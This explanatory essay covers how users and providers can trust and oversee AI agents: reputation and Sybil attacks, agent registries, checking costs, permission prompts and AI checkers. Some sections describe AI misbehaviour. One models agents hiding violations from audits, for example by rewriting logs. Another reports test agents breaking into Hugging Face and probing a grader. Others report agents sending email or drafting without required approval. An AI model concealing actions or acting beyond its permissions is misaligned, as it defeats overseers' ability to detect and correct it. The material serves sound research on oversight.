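Teacy and colleagues simulated a market with 20 raters and 101 providers, whose reliabilities were evenly spaced from 0 to 1. They varied how many raters lied by reporting the opposite of what they had seen. With no liars or with ten, TRAVOS estimated reliability better than a fixed guess of 0.5. When all 20 raters lied, it did worse than the guess, although its estimates improved as it gained experience of them. In the markets with liars, it did at least as well as a version of the beta system that discards reports far from the average, a method that depends on most raters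 being honest.

TRAVOS needs plenty of history with each rater, though. With ten liars and only ten earlier dealings to judge each rater by, adding other people's opinions temporarily made the estimates worse than direct experience alone. The problem disappeared with 20 dealings. A person who books two hotels a year would never collect that much history, but a company that runs personal agents for thousands of users could pool their results. TRAVOS also assumes that providers don't change over time, so if a hotel came under new management, the estimates for both the hotel and its raters would become unreliable.

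A marketplace can pay raters for honest reports instead of trying to detect liars. In a scheme by Jurca and Faltings, which Ramchurn and colleagues describe, agents buy and sell reports, and a seller gets paid only if its report matches the next one about the same agent. A lone liar gradually loses money, but the scheme rewards false reports if most raters lie or agree on what to say.

### Fake names and fresh starts

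Lying is easier when one person can pose as many raters, a tactic security researchers call a Sybil attack. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, partly from honest sales and partly from rating each other. The buyer became suspicious just before the purchase.

Judging raters by their history gives limited protection, because a rater with a new name has no history. With five bands, TRAVOS gives an unknown rater 20% credence. If a hotel with no record invents 100 customers, each reporting 100 perfect stays, its trust estimate rises from 0.50 to about 0.73. More fake customers would hardly raise it further, but 0.73 may already be enough to beat an honest hotel with a short record.

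Under the beta formula, an agent with a poor record can also benefit from rejoining under a new name. A hotel with 3 good bookings and 7 bad ones scores 0.33, but registering again returns it to 0.50. Giving newcomers the lowest possible score, as SPORAS does, removes this incentive but also penalises honest newcomers. The 2004 survey's requirements for reputation systems include both that changing identity should leave an agent worse off and that newcomers should not start with a low reputation.

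Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, calculated the loss this conflict causes. In their model, players meet in random pairs. If both cooperate, each gains 1; if both cheat, each gains 0. Someone who cheats a cooperator gains 2, while the cooperator loses 1. In every round, a fraction α of players leaves and newcomers replace them. If names are permanent, cheating anyone who cheated in the previous round is enough to keep almost everyone cooperating. If new names are free, a cheater can avoid this punishment by returning as a newcomer.

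Players can still cooperate if newcomers "pay their dues" by letting established players cheat them for a while. A cheater who takes a new name then has to go through this again. The average gain per round is 1 − α/(2 − α), where α is the fraction of players who leave each round. This is about 0.95 when a tenth of the players leave, compared with 1 if names are permanent. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other stable arrangement does significantly better in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes. Players will discard an established name unless it is worth enough more than a new one, and the least wasteful way to create this difference is to transfer some benefit from newcomers to established players. A hotel's agent could do this by charging less at first, or by accepting payment only after check-in.

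An entry fee serves the same purpose more openly but keeps some people out. A deposit of 5,000 euros might exclude a family guesthouse and still not deter a hotel chain. Friedman and Resnick therefore propose identifiers that each person can get only once for a given marketplace. The user seals a new pseudonym in an envelope with carbon paper and signs the outside. An intermediary checks the signature and the person's eligibility, then signs the envelope without opening it, and the carbon paper copies the intermediary's signature onto the pseudonym. With a cryptographic version of this procedure, users can prove that a pseudonym is their only one without revealing who they are. Ford and Strauss propose issuing one pseudonym per person at in-person gatherings. For the hotel booking, such an identifier would have to belong to the hotel, because one owner can run any number of agents.

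### What registries of agents can prove

Several current systems give agents a public identity. In the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol, which Google introduced in 2025, an agent publishes an "agent card", a file that lists its name, skills and address. The publisher can sign the card digitally. A valid signature shows that whoever holds the signing key issued the card and that nobody has altered it since. It doesn't show whether the listed skills are real, and the user still needs a way to link the key to a particular business, such as a hotel.

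ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for keeping such records on blockchains, shared ledgers that no single company controls. RNWY, a service that registers agents, says the standard was proposed in August 2025 and launched on Ethereum's main network on 29 January 2026. The standard defines separate registries for identities, feedback and validation. In the validation registry, others can record checks of an agent's work. Anyone can register an agent without permission.

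Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, studied the identity and feedback records on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. Most registrations were placeholders, and most reviewers showed signs of coordinated Sybil behaviour:

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registrations with a valid file and a working address | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers showing coordinated Sybil behaviour | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
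| Rated agents with no valid feedback after removing the suspect reviews | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Xiong and colleagues conclude that the feedback registry, as currently deployed, can't serve as a signal of trust. Feedback was rarely based on dealings that anyone could verify, and manipulating it cost very little. RNWY quotes the standard's own warning that "Sybil attacks are possible". Under the standard, whoever uses the reviews decides how to filter them, so two marketplaces could show very different scores for the same hotel's agent.

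The ratings are also hard to combine. According to Ethernal, a company that describes the standard for developers, a feedback value can record whether an agent was reachable or how many milliseconds it took to respond. Averaging the two would be meaningless, and neither measures whether the room was quiet.

*Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, a study posted on an Ethereum research forum, used data from Ethereum's main network. In the accompanying discussion, its author cautioned that these data probably miss much of what agents do because transaction costs there are high, and that the Base network has far more activity. In the study by Xiong and colleagues, Base has the largest share of working agents but also the largest share of suspect reviewers, so its greater activity doesn't make its ratings more credible.

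An agent's record can also be scattered across blockchains. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a proposal on the same forum, counts about 200,000 registered agents on more than 23 blockchains and about 194,000 pieces of feedback. Its author's agent has three identities with separate scores, and nothing on the blockchains proves that they belong together. Feedback is also sparse, averaging less than one piece per agent even if all of it is honest. Under the beta formula, one good report raises an unknown agent's score only to 0.67.

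Better registries could solve many of these problems without showing whether an agent decides well. Huynh and colleagues draw this distinction when discussing older security systems, which check a user's certificates to protect themselves from people who have no right to use them. A user choosing a hotel's agent needs protection from an unreliable provider, and a certificate of identity doesn't show how reliable the provider is. The agent might have a valid signature and still quote a price for the wrong week. Identity is still necessary, because without it users can't tell which agent a rating refers to or whom to complain to.

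### What raters must be able to judge

All these uses of ratings assume that raters can tell a good outcome from a bad one. TRAVOS requires raters to classify outcomes the same way as the agent that reads their reports, and in FIRE's simulation consumers observed exactly how much each dealing was worth to them. The hotel customer can't measure a booking's value that exactly. If the search agent left out an equally good room at 520 euros, a customer who paid 580 may honestly report a good booking.

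Honest mistakes of this kind don't average out as reports accumulate. Suppose a hotel keeps its word in 70% of bookings, but customers notice only half of the failures. After 1,000 bookings, its ratings would show 850 good outcomes and 150 bad ones. The estimated reliability would be 0.85, with a 95% range of roughly 0.83 to 0.87, far above the true value of 0.70. A user who saves 60 euros when the hotel keeps its word and loses 240 when it doesn't would book with confidence, but lose 30 euros per booking on average.

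## Deciding how much to check

Even good reliability estimates describe bookings in general, so the user still has to decide whether a particular booking is worth ten minutes of checking.

### What a check is worth

A check is worth making when p × d × L is more than the check costs, where p is the chance of an error, d is the chance that the check catches it, and L is the loss avoided by catching it. Suppose 2% of the personal agent's bookings contain an error that would waste the full 600 euros, such as a non-refundable room in the wrong week. A check that catches 90% of these errors is worth 0.02 × 0.9 × 600 = 10.80 euros, while one that catches 15% is worth 1.80 euros. If either check takes ten minutes and the user values their time at 30 euros an hour, it costs 5 euros, so only the first is worth making.

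A user who checks badly can therefore be right not to check. With d at 0.15, each check costs this user 3.20 euros more than it saves. A different kind of check would be better, such as comparing the hotel's own confirmation with the original request instead of rereading the agent's summary. Few users know their own d, although researchers have measured it for people who approve agents' actions.

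L depends on timing, because finding an error saves almost nothing once the user can no longer cancel. A second check is also worth much less than the first. After a check with d = 0.9, only 0.2% of bookings still contain an undetected error, so another equally good and independent check is worth 1.08 euros. False alarms also reduce a check's value, by about 0.78 euros if the user wrongly rejects 8% of sound bookings at a cost of 10 euros each.

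*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models the same trade-off for a worker who can do a task by hand, delegate it to AI, or delegate it and choose how much effort to put into checking the result. In this model, L is what the worker gains by redoing a failed task, after allowing for the work involved and the chance of failing again. Although the model assumes no bias or laziness, workers who are poor at spotting errors may do best by delegating without checking.

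Small differences in skill can also change behaviour abruptly. With the model's default values, the AI succeeds 65% of the time and the worker 75%. A worker who is fairly quick at the task does all of it by hand if their checking skill is below a certain level. Just above that level, they delegate everything and catch about 35% of the AI's errors, for a success rate of about 74%. The worker saves effort, but the employer, who has more to lose from failures, ends up slightly worse off. Something similar happens when an employee books hotels with the company's money, because the employee's own L is far below 600 euros.

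To show how real data could fit the model, Huang and colleagues used 38 chest X-ray cases read by one clinician. Working alone, the clinician got all 14 diagnoses right in 44.7% of cases, compared with 36.8% for the AI. With the AI's help, the clinician took about a third less time but got all 14 right in only 39.5% of cases. In the model, this result corresponds to catching about 9% of the AI's errors. One clinician's results don't test the theory, but they make a d of 0.15 seem more plausible.

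A more accurate agent can leave more errors in the final bookings, because the user may stop checking. For the user whose 5-euro check catches 90% of errors, checking is no longer worthwhile once p falls below about 0.93%. If p falls from 2% to 0.9% and the user stops checking, the share of bookings with unnoticed errors rises from 0.2% to 0.9%. The user still gains, because the average cost of checks and losses falls from 6.20 to 5.40 euros per booking. But an employer who pays for the bad bookings and saves none of the time would pay for more than four times as many.

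### Choosing what to check

The effort of checking is often easier to change than the agent's error rate. *The Checking Problem* (2026), which concerns AI tools in regulated firms, argues that this effort is the main limit on their use. Checking every output is worthwhile when it takes much less effort than doing the work, as when a tool copies figures out of documents, but not when it takes nearly as long as making the decision. In the hotel booking, comparing the dates takes a minute, but confirming that there was no better room means searching the city again, so the user might as well have booked the room themselves.

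*The Checking Problem* recommends asking vendors whether a tool can detect when it is wrong, which matters because p varies between bookings. Suppose the agent marks a tenth of its bookings as doubtful, and 12% of those are wrong, compared with about 0.9% of the rest. The overall error rate is still 2%, but a check with d = 0.9 is worth about 65 euros on a doubtful booking and 4.80 euros on any other. If each check costs 5 euros, the user should check only the doubtful bookings.

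Disagreement among agents can be a misleading sign of doubt. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models nine AI workers that vote on an answer and a verifier that can overrule the majority. When every check uses the same resources, moving checks to the votes where they remove the most error reduces total error. In one of the paper's settings, each worker is wrong 20% of the time in ordinary cases but 90% of the time in the one case in ten where they tend to fail together. A unanimous vote is then wrong about 24% of the time and a 5–4 vote about 21%. Checking the unanimous votes helps only if the verifier doesn't fail in the same cases as the workers.

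When a task has many steps, the user also has to choose when to check. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) watched eight people supervise agents on tasks such as booking travel and editing images. Seven disliked having to wait until the end. When the result was wrong, they usually read the steps from the beginning to find the first mistake, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid the rest. Checking early takes time even if nothing is wrong, but checking late may leave more steps to search and redo.

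Zhou and colleagues built a model that chooses checkpoints to minimise the user's expected total time, given each step's chance of success. They tested it with 48 people supervising simulated agents with built-in mistakes. Intermediate checks cut completion time by 13.54% compared with checking only at the end, and 81% of participants preferred them.

The model assumes that users recognise a wrong result when they see one. In two hotel-booking trials of the earlier study, participants missed an error, partly because it was unclear what counted as wrong. For instance, the agent sometimes chose a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport. The model also minimises time rather than money, but a check before an irreversible payment may be worth making even if it slows the whole task down.

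### Sampling when there are too many actions

A company that runs agents for thousands of customers can't check everything the agents do. The Observer opinion piece *A.I. Needs an Audit Trail. It Also Needs Someone to Own It* (2026) suggests that a person can read all the output of five agents but only a sample of the output of 30, and that nobody reads everything 300 agents produce.

If a share q of actions is bad, n random checks include at least one bad action with probability 1 − (1 − q)^n. When 1% of actions are bad, 50 checks find at least one with probability 0.39, and 300 checks with probability 0.95. This assumes the reviewer recognises every bad action. If the reviewer recognises only 15% of them, the probability after 300 checks is 0.36, and reaching 0.95 takes about 2,000 checks.

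Random checks are better for estimating how often agents err than for stopping their errors. If the agents take 10,000 actions and 100 are bad, a random sample of 300 contains about three of the bad ones on average, and the other 97 or so go ahead.

Random sampling is unlikely to catch rare, severe errors unless the sample is very large. Suppose an agent sends 20,000 euros to the wrong account in one of every 10,000 actions. The average loss is 2 euros per action, ten times the loss from an error that affects 1% of actions and costs 20 euros. Yet a reviewer who checks 300 random actions has only a 3% chance of finding the rare error. A 95% chance would require about 30,000 checks. An agent that makes this error is therefore almost as likely to produce a clean sample of 300 as one that never does. Even if the reviewer finds such a payment, it may be too late to recover the money.

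It makes more sense to select actions by how much harm they could do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that only 0.8% of almost a million agent actions were irreversible. At that rate, 10,000 actions would include 80 irreversible ones, and a reviewer could check all of them for about a quarter of the effort of 300 random checks. However, the company using the agents would need to identify these actions before they happened, and the 0.8% estimate relies on classifications by Claude, Anthropic's own model.

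Software can also flag suspicious actions for people to review, but it may flag more than they can check. Jin, Sokol and Wagman (2026), in *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring*, model a regulator that uses AI to monitor a firm, and find that partial investment in monitoring can produce congestion instead of deterrence. When human review is scarce, false alarms matter as much as detection. For example, if 100 of 10,000 actions are bad, a monitor that flags 90% of the bad actions and 5% of the good ones produces 585 flags. A reviewer with time for 100 of them would find about 15 bad actions. If the monitor flagged only 1% of the good actions, the same reviewer would find about 48.

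### When an agent can hide what it did

All of these calculations treat errors as accidents that leave the same evidence whether or not anyone checks. In *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, an October 2026 working paper for the National Bureau of Economic Research, Gans and Holden (2026) ask what happens if an agent responds to the prospect of a check. Their predictions come from theory, not from measurements of how agents behave.

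The players are a provider and an agent. The provider commits to a random choice of checks and writes the agent's training objective, including the penalties for misconduct. The agent chooses between an authorised action and an unauthorised one. If it takes the unauthorised one, it also chooses how much to conceal, perhaps by rewriting its command history or working through a part of the system that keeps fewer records. Concealment has some disadvantage for the agent but makes detection less likely.

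Suppose that the penalty is 100 points, that an audit detects 80% of open violations and 20% of concealed ones, and that concealing a violation means losing 3 points.

| | Provider audits 4% of actions | Provider audits 10% of actions |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of violating openly | 3.2 points | 8 points |
| Expected cost of violating and concealing | 3.8 points | 5 points |
| Cheaper choice for a violator | Act openly | Conceal |
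| Agents that still violate | Those gaining over 3.2 points | Those gaining over 5 points |
| Chance of detecting each violation | 3.2% | 2% |

More audits deter the agents that would gain between 3.2 and 5 points from a violation. Agents that would gain more still violate, but they now benefit from concealing it, so the provider is less likely to catch them than before. In Gans and Holden's general model, stronger auditing also increases concealment among the agents that still violate, and the chance of catching them can fall. A provider that detects fewer violations therefore can't conclude that its agents are behaving better.

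Rare audits can deter every agent under three conditions. The most basic is that some evidence of a violation must remain even after an agent tries to hide it. If an agent can erase all the evidence by giving up 3 points, it will commit any violation that gains it more than 3, no matter how large the penalty is or how often the provider audits.

Penalties must also be able to exceed the loss of the task's reward. Economists have long argued that large penalties can replace frequent inspections, but a person can't pay more than they have. A provider can set a much larger penalty in an agent's training objective. In the example above, with a penalty of 10,000 points, auditing only 1% of actions would deter any agent that gains less than 23 points.

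Finally, the agent must not be able to find out before it acts whether it will be audited. Suppose an agent gains 10 points from a violation but loses 2 points by checking whether an audit is coming. If it violates only when no audit is coming, it still gains on average unless the provider audits at least 80% of actions. A larger penalty wouldn't lower that figure, because the agent would never be caught.

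Gans and Holden apply these conditions to an incident in July 2026, when agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Many of the agents already had the answers they needed, but they expected a check on how they had obtained them and looked for ways to defeat it, although OpenAI's grader made no such check. Gans and Holden conclude that the evidence of the main violation withstood the agents' attempts to alter it, but the other two conditions were not met. A disqualified agent could lose no more than its credit for the task, and the grading method was fixed in advance, so agents could benefit from learning about it. Because agents got no credit for stopping, an unauthorised attempt was never worse for them than giving up, but it could be if they were given credit for stopping.

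The incident fits the theory but doesn't test it. In the model, agents are assumed to weigh gains against penalties and know the odds of an audit, but Gans and Holden acknowledge that a stated penalty may not change which action an agent prefers. The hotel customer can't set any agent's objective, but can choose bookings to check without telling the agent in advance, and use evidence that the agent can't alter, such as a card statement.

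### What users do as they gain experience

Anthropic's study also shows how people's checking changes as they gain experience with Claude Code, a programming agent that by default asks the user to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share is over 40%. More experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops), compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions.

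Anthropic interprets this as a change of method. New users approve each action in advance and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, which suggests that at least some users were following closely. If this interpretation is right, experienced users direct their attention better. The p × d × L rule also supports checking routine actions less often if users have learned that these seldom fail.

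The same figures could also reflect growing complacency. Lee and See observed that people monitor a machine less as they come to trust it, and even at the higher rate, users leave about 91% of turns uninterrupted. In other data from Anthropic, people were involved in at most 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones, although approving each step is also less practical in a long task. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) describes an analysis by Oxford and SaferAI researchers of how oversight can weaken inside AI companies. Exceptions to permission rules accumulate, and staff remove monitoring rules that have never flagged a real problem. Each removal may seem sensible even if the rule works perfectly, because a rule against a one-in-10,000 error would go a long time without flagging one.

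The rise in interruptions is some evidence that users aren't just neglecting to check, since users who had stopped watching would have little reason to interrupt more. But it doesn't show that they interrupt at the right moments. 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, which had nothing to do with errors. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more input, and people who found the agent unreliable may have quit long before their 750th session. Anthropic adds that the default settings push new users towards approving every action, so part of the change may come from users choosing the settings they prefer.

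Above all, the data don't show how many errors users missed. Users who check less may be directing their attention better, in which case they would still catch most of the serious errors, or they may be growing complacent, in which case their checking would fall faster than the risk. To find out which, researchers could plant harmless errors of varying apparent severity in automatically approved sessions and count how many of them users stop. The results for programmers might not apply to hotel customers, because a programmer can run the code to see whether it works, while a hotel customer may not see the room until check-in.

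## Approving actions before they happen

A hotel customer can at least look at the payment before it goes out. Some agents pause before paying and wait for the user to approve or reject the payment, while others let the user decide earlier or leave the decision to software.

### Four ways to give permission

A user can approve the agent's plan, approve each action, set standing rules, or leave the decision to an AI checker, a model that reviews another agent's actions. A request to approve one action before the agent carries it out is a permission prompt. In the hotel booking, the four methods might look like this:

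| Method | What the user sees | What the user must know to judge it |
|---|---|---|
| Approve a plan | Search for rooms, get three quotes, pay for the best one | Whether the steps cover the whole request, and which action each step will lead to |
| Approve each action | Pay 580 euros to Marlin Hospitality Ltd | Whether that company runs the hotel, and which dates and terms the payment covers |
| Set standing rules | Payments up to 600 euros: allow, ask or never | Which future payments the rule will apply to |
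| Use an AI checker | Nothing, unless it blocks something | How often it lets bad payments through and blocks good ones |

A permission prompt is the most concrete of the four, but it shows one action without its context. The prompt for 580 euros doesn't show that the search agent left out a cheaper hotel. Prompts can also be hard to understand. Programming agents often show the command they are about to run, which is little help to a user who doesn't know what it does.

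Users don't always get the method they chose. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. Most either asked for permission very often or relied on AI checkers that users could barely control. ChatGPT's chat mode asked before every action that needed permission and offered no way to approve actions in advance. Its agent mode, which works in a remote browser, had no permission settings and opened Gmail without asking.

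In the Claude chatbot, users could set each permission to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". Under "Needs approval", Claude still created an email draft without asking. When questioned, it said it had inferred permission from the request. Users could prevent this only by cutting off its access to the tool. Companies change these products often, but the case shows that users can't assume an agent will ask before every action that needs approval.

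An agent may pause for reasons other than to request approval. Most of the agents that Zhou and colleagues tried ran whole tasks without stopping to ask the user. Those that did stop were usually missing something, such as a login or payment details, and didn't ask whether their work so far was right.

### What a 97% approval rate can hide

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93% and warned of approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

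Neither figure proves that users are careless, because most prompts are probably harmless and a careful user would approve those too. Suppose 100 of 10,000 prompts are bad, and two users each refuse 300. The careful user refuses all 100 bad ones and 200 harmless ones that looked odd, while the careless user refuses 14 bad ones and 286 harmless ones. Both approve 97% of prompts. Telling them apart would require knowing how often each refuses prompts that are known to be bad.

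Users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they examine plans more closely than permission prompts. That may be true, but a plan also gives users more to object to. A developer might reject a safe plan because it would take the project in the wrong direction, but would have little reason to reject a command that lists the files in a folder.

### One dangerous command per tester

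Researchers have to plant bad permission prompts to measure how often people refuse them. Anthropic published a study that did this in August 2026, when it announced that an AI checker would replace permission prompts as the default in Claude Code for most individual and team plans. In October it announced the same default for most of its Claude apps.

A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study. They worked in an environment made for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one ordinary permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it never ran anything dangerous.

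The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. The AI checker blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the checker blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only 6 that the checker allowed. The remaining numbers follow from these:

| | Checker blocked | Checker allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

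A person who reviewed only the commands the checker let through would therefore have caught 6 of 116 dangerous ones, or about 5%. If testers had spotted these as often as they spotted other dangerous commands, they would have caught about 16. The commands the checker missed seem to have been harder for people to spot too, and adding the testers would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

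Testers also did worse as sessions went on. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the checker's rate stayed the same.

### Testing the study

Anthropic was justifying a change to its own product, and its checker did better than people in the comparison. The company doesn't list the commands, so outsiders can't judge whether they were mostly the kinds the checker is designed to block. It also doesn't report how many harmless commands each side refused, and a checker that blocked everything would have scored 100%. These objections mainly concern the gap between people's scores and the checker's.

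The 13.6% refusal rate is also uncertain. With 1,053 testers, chance would move it by only about two percentage points either way, but the testers' situation could matter much more. The code wasn't theirs, and they would have lost nothing if the command had destroyed it. Approving a risky command in a practice environment can be sensible. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 115 software practitioners. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 82.2% said they were more likely to grant permission when the agent worked in a controlled or isolated environment. People protecting their own projects would probably refuse more than 13.6% of dangerous commands.

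How much more is unclear, although another experiment suggests the rate depends heavily on the setting. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through one simulated day. The agent attempted 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a 25-dollar lounge pass or reading private messages. People who approved every action individually blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions.

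These participants also had nothing at stake, so a lack of stakes can't by itself explain the 14% refusal rate. But they read plain-language descriptions instead of commands and made only 18 decisions, more than a third of which involved an unwanted action. The actions also differed, and most people let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which was outside the task but hardly dangerous. The two rates therefore don't reflect the same skill, and neither measures how well people review prompts in general.

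The objection about stakes applies less to the fall from 17% to 5%. Testers had as little to lose at the first prompt as at the fiftieth, so low stakes would lower both figures. They could explain the fall only if people lose interest faster when the code isn't theirs.

A more serious problem is that each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the 17% and the 5% come from different people. Someone who clicks quickly gets through 50 prompts sooner than someone who reads each one, so the late group may have contained more quick clickers from the start. Anthropic doesn't say how large this group was. If it was 60 people, 5% would mean three refusals, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 14%.

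Even if the fall is real, tiredness is only one possible reason. Testers may instead have learned that the agent's requests were fine. After 50 harmless prompts in a row, the beta formula used for hotel ratings would give a 51/52, or 98%, chance that the next one is harmless. A break would reduce fatigue but wouldn't change what testers had learned to expect.

Salerno and colleagues heard from one practitioner who "stopped caring" after many similar requests, and from others who described rushing to deliver. In the survey, 33.6% of respondents said they had become less careful with permission requests over time. But fatigue within a session can't be the main reason testers rejected so few dangerous commands, because they approved about 83% of them even near the beginning.

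Anthropic also has data from real projects, where people did have something to lose. It used a model to grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, based on how harmful the agent's actions were and how explicitly the user had asked for them. Among these sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the AI checker. An action counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database.

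These figures agree with the experiment's results, but users had chosen their own settings. People who wanted to approve each action may have been working on riskier projects, and flagged sessions aren't typical. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. In its earlier post, the company says the checker is not a "drop-in replacement for careful human review" in such cases. This advice is compatible with the experiment, which measured how paid testers reviewed prompts, not how well a careful person could.

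### Why good-looking plans get through

Approving a plan takes only one decision, made while the plan is still easy to change, but the user has to notice what is wrong with it. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used an agent to do six everyday tasks in a simulation, including booking flights and paying off a credit card. Some participants could edit the agent's plan, some could approve or correct each action, some could do both, and some could do neither.

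Three of the six plans had flaws, and most participants trusted those too. Depending on the task and the group, only 3% to 27% of participants judged the flawed plans correctly. Being able to edit a plan generally didn't change this. One participant said that the plans "look nice" and left no room for improvement.

Editing also did harm on the three tasks where the plan was already right, lowering average quality from 5 out of 5 to between 4.3 and 4.8. Taking part in planning and execution increased people's mental load and lowered their confidence in the outcome.

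Letting users edit the agent's plan helped in one case. The agent had to buy 10,000 euros and sell 5,000 dollars, but its plan put both transactions into one step, and it could carry out only one action per step. Between 10% and 13% of the people who could edit the plan got the right result, compared with none of those who had to accept it as it was. Approving each action didn't help, because no prompt appears for an action the agent omits. Similarly, a user who approves every payment in a hotel booking won't see that the agent never requested the second room.

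Approving actions worked better when the plan was right but the agent carried it out badly. For a trip to Japan, the agent tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Only 22% to 23% of people who could step in got a correct result, compared with at most 6% of those who left the agent alone.

The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is far weaker than current models, so the success rates are out of date. The finding about trust may be less dated. People approved flawed plans because the plans were orderly and seemed to cover the request, and newer models are at least as good at writing such plans.

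### Rules set in advance

Standing rules spare the user most of the prompts, and many programmers use them. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version in June 2026 had written a rule that lets certain commands run without a prompt, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Many of these rules are broader than they look. Anthropic reports that 5% of them allow any command, and another 43% allow anything that runs through a programming language such as Python, which is much the same in practice because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere.

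At some point, 62% of users have turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and 25% of interactive sessions start with the checks off. This makes the 97% approval rate harder to interpret. If rules have already removed the most routine prompts, the remaining ones deserve more attention than average. The least patient users may also no longer see any prompts, so they don't count towards the rate.

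Rules this broad offer little protection, but cautious ones may not save users much work. In Yan's simulated day, 35 of the participants first set a rule for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so they were still prompted for most decisions.

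The group with rules blocked about 20 percentage points fewer of the unwanted actions than people who approved every action individually. Participants had themselves approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead, and only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. They approved 67% of the unwanted actions they saw, compared with 40% in the group without rules. Both groups felt about equally in control.

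Part of this difference arises because some people didn't see all the prompts. Those who chose "never" for private information, for example, blocked those actions in advance and so had no chance to refuse them. But the group with rules still did worse when these automatic blocks were counted in its favour. Yan's experiment can't show why, though people who had already set rules may have felt that they had done their part. Yan also added participants to this group after the initial random assignment, but the result was similar without them.

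Most participants had reason to avoid a firm rule on spending, since "never spend money" would also have blocked the airport ride they needed. Nothing in the day's task required access to private information, so "never" would not have blocked anything they needed there, but 23 of the 35 still chose "ask". They didn't know in advance what the task would require, and a user setting rules for a new agent wouldn't either.

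Yan suggests that an agent could learn from repeated decisions and propose narrower rules for the user to confirm, such as always allowing messages to one person. Salerno and colleagues warn against inferring too much from repeated approvals, which may come from fatigue or a deadline. If a user approved ten hotel payments without looking, a rule based on those approvals would make the habit permanent, and the user might confirm the rule just as quickly.

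### Which actions people want to approve

People still want to approve some actions before they happen. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students use OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own computer, for five tasks. In one task, the agent wrote and sent an email to a professor without showing it to the student first. On a scale from 1 to 5, the students' wish to be asked first averaged 4.65 for this task and at most 2.85 for the others. Their trust was also lowest for this task, at 3.10.

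High stakes alone didn't make students want to be asked first. Their wish to be asked averaged only 2.40 when the agent had to identify the right version of an assignment to hand in, which the researchers considered the highest-stakes task. The agent only named a file, which the student could check before submitting, whereas an email to a professor can't be taken back.

Pochampally and colleagues call the students' reaction delegation regret, which people feel when an agent goes beyond what they would have authorised, even if it does the work well. All 20 students objected that the agent had sent the email without asking, though most found the text adequate or good. In another task, 8 students were surprised that the agent had saved a schedule as a file without telling them, although the schedule was useful. The regret therefore came mainly from the agent overstepping its authority.

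The email also got the lowest rating for success, 3.70 compared with at least 4.30 for the other tasks, so its quality may have played some part. Every student did the tasks in the same order and used an agent that never showed an email before sending it. The task was to draft and send the email, and one student admitted telling the agent to send it but still thought it should have let a person review it first. By that standard, an agent can overstep its authority by doing exactly what the user said. A user who writes "book a room" has also asked the agent to pay for it, but may still expect to see the room before the agent pays.

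The practitioners surveyed by Salerno and colleagues made similar distinctions. Almost all (98.1%) were more willing to let an agent read things than to grant other permissions, and 76.6% examined requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely. Most said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data (61.7%) or to email and other personal information (58.9%). A personal agent could hardly book hotels without some of that personal information.

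Asking users to approve only costly or irreversible actions makes sense even if they review prompts badly. Suppose a prompt takes ten seconds, which costs about 8 cents at 30 euros an hour, and the user catches 13.6% of bad actions. If a bad payment wastes 600 euros, the prompt is worth showing when more than about one payment in 1,000 is bad. If an action can waste at most 1 euro, the prompt is worth showing only when more than 60% of such actions are bad. Users might also read each prompt more carefully if there were fewer of them, but the testers approved most dangerous commands even early in a session, which suggests that this wouldn't be enough. A prompt that shows the email itself, or the room, dates and cancellation terms, would at least give users something they can judge.

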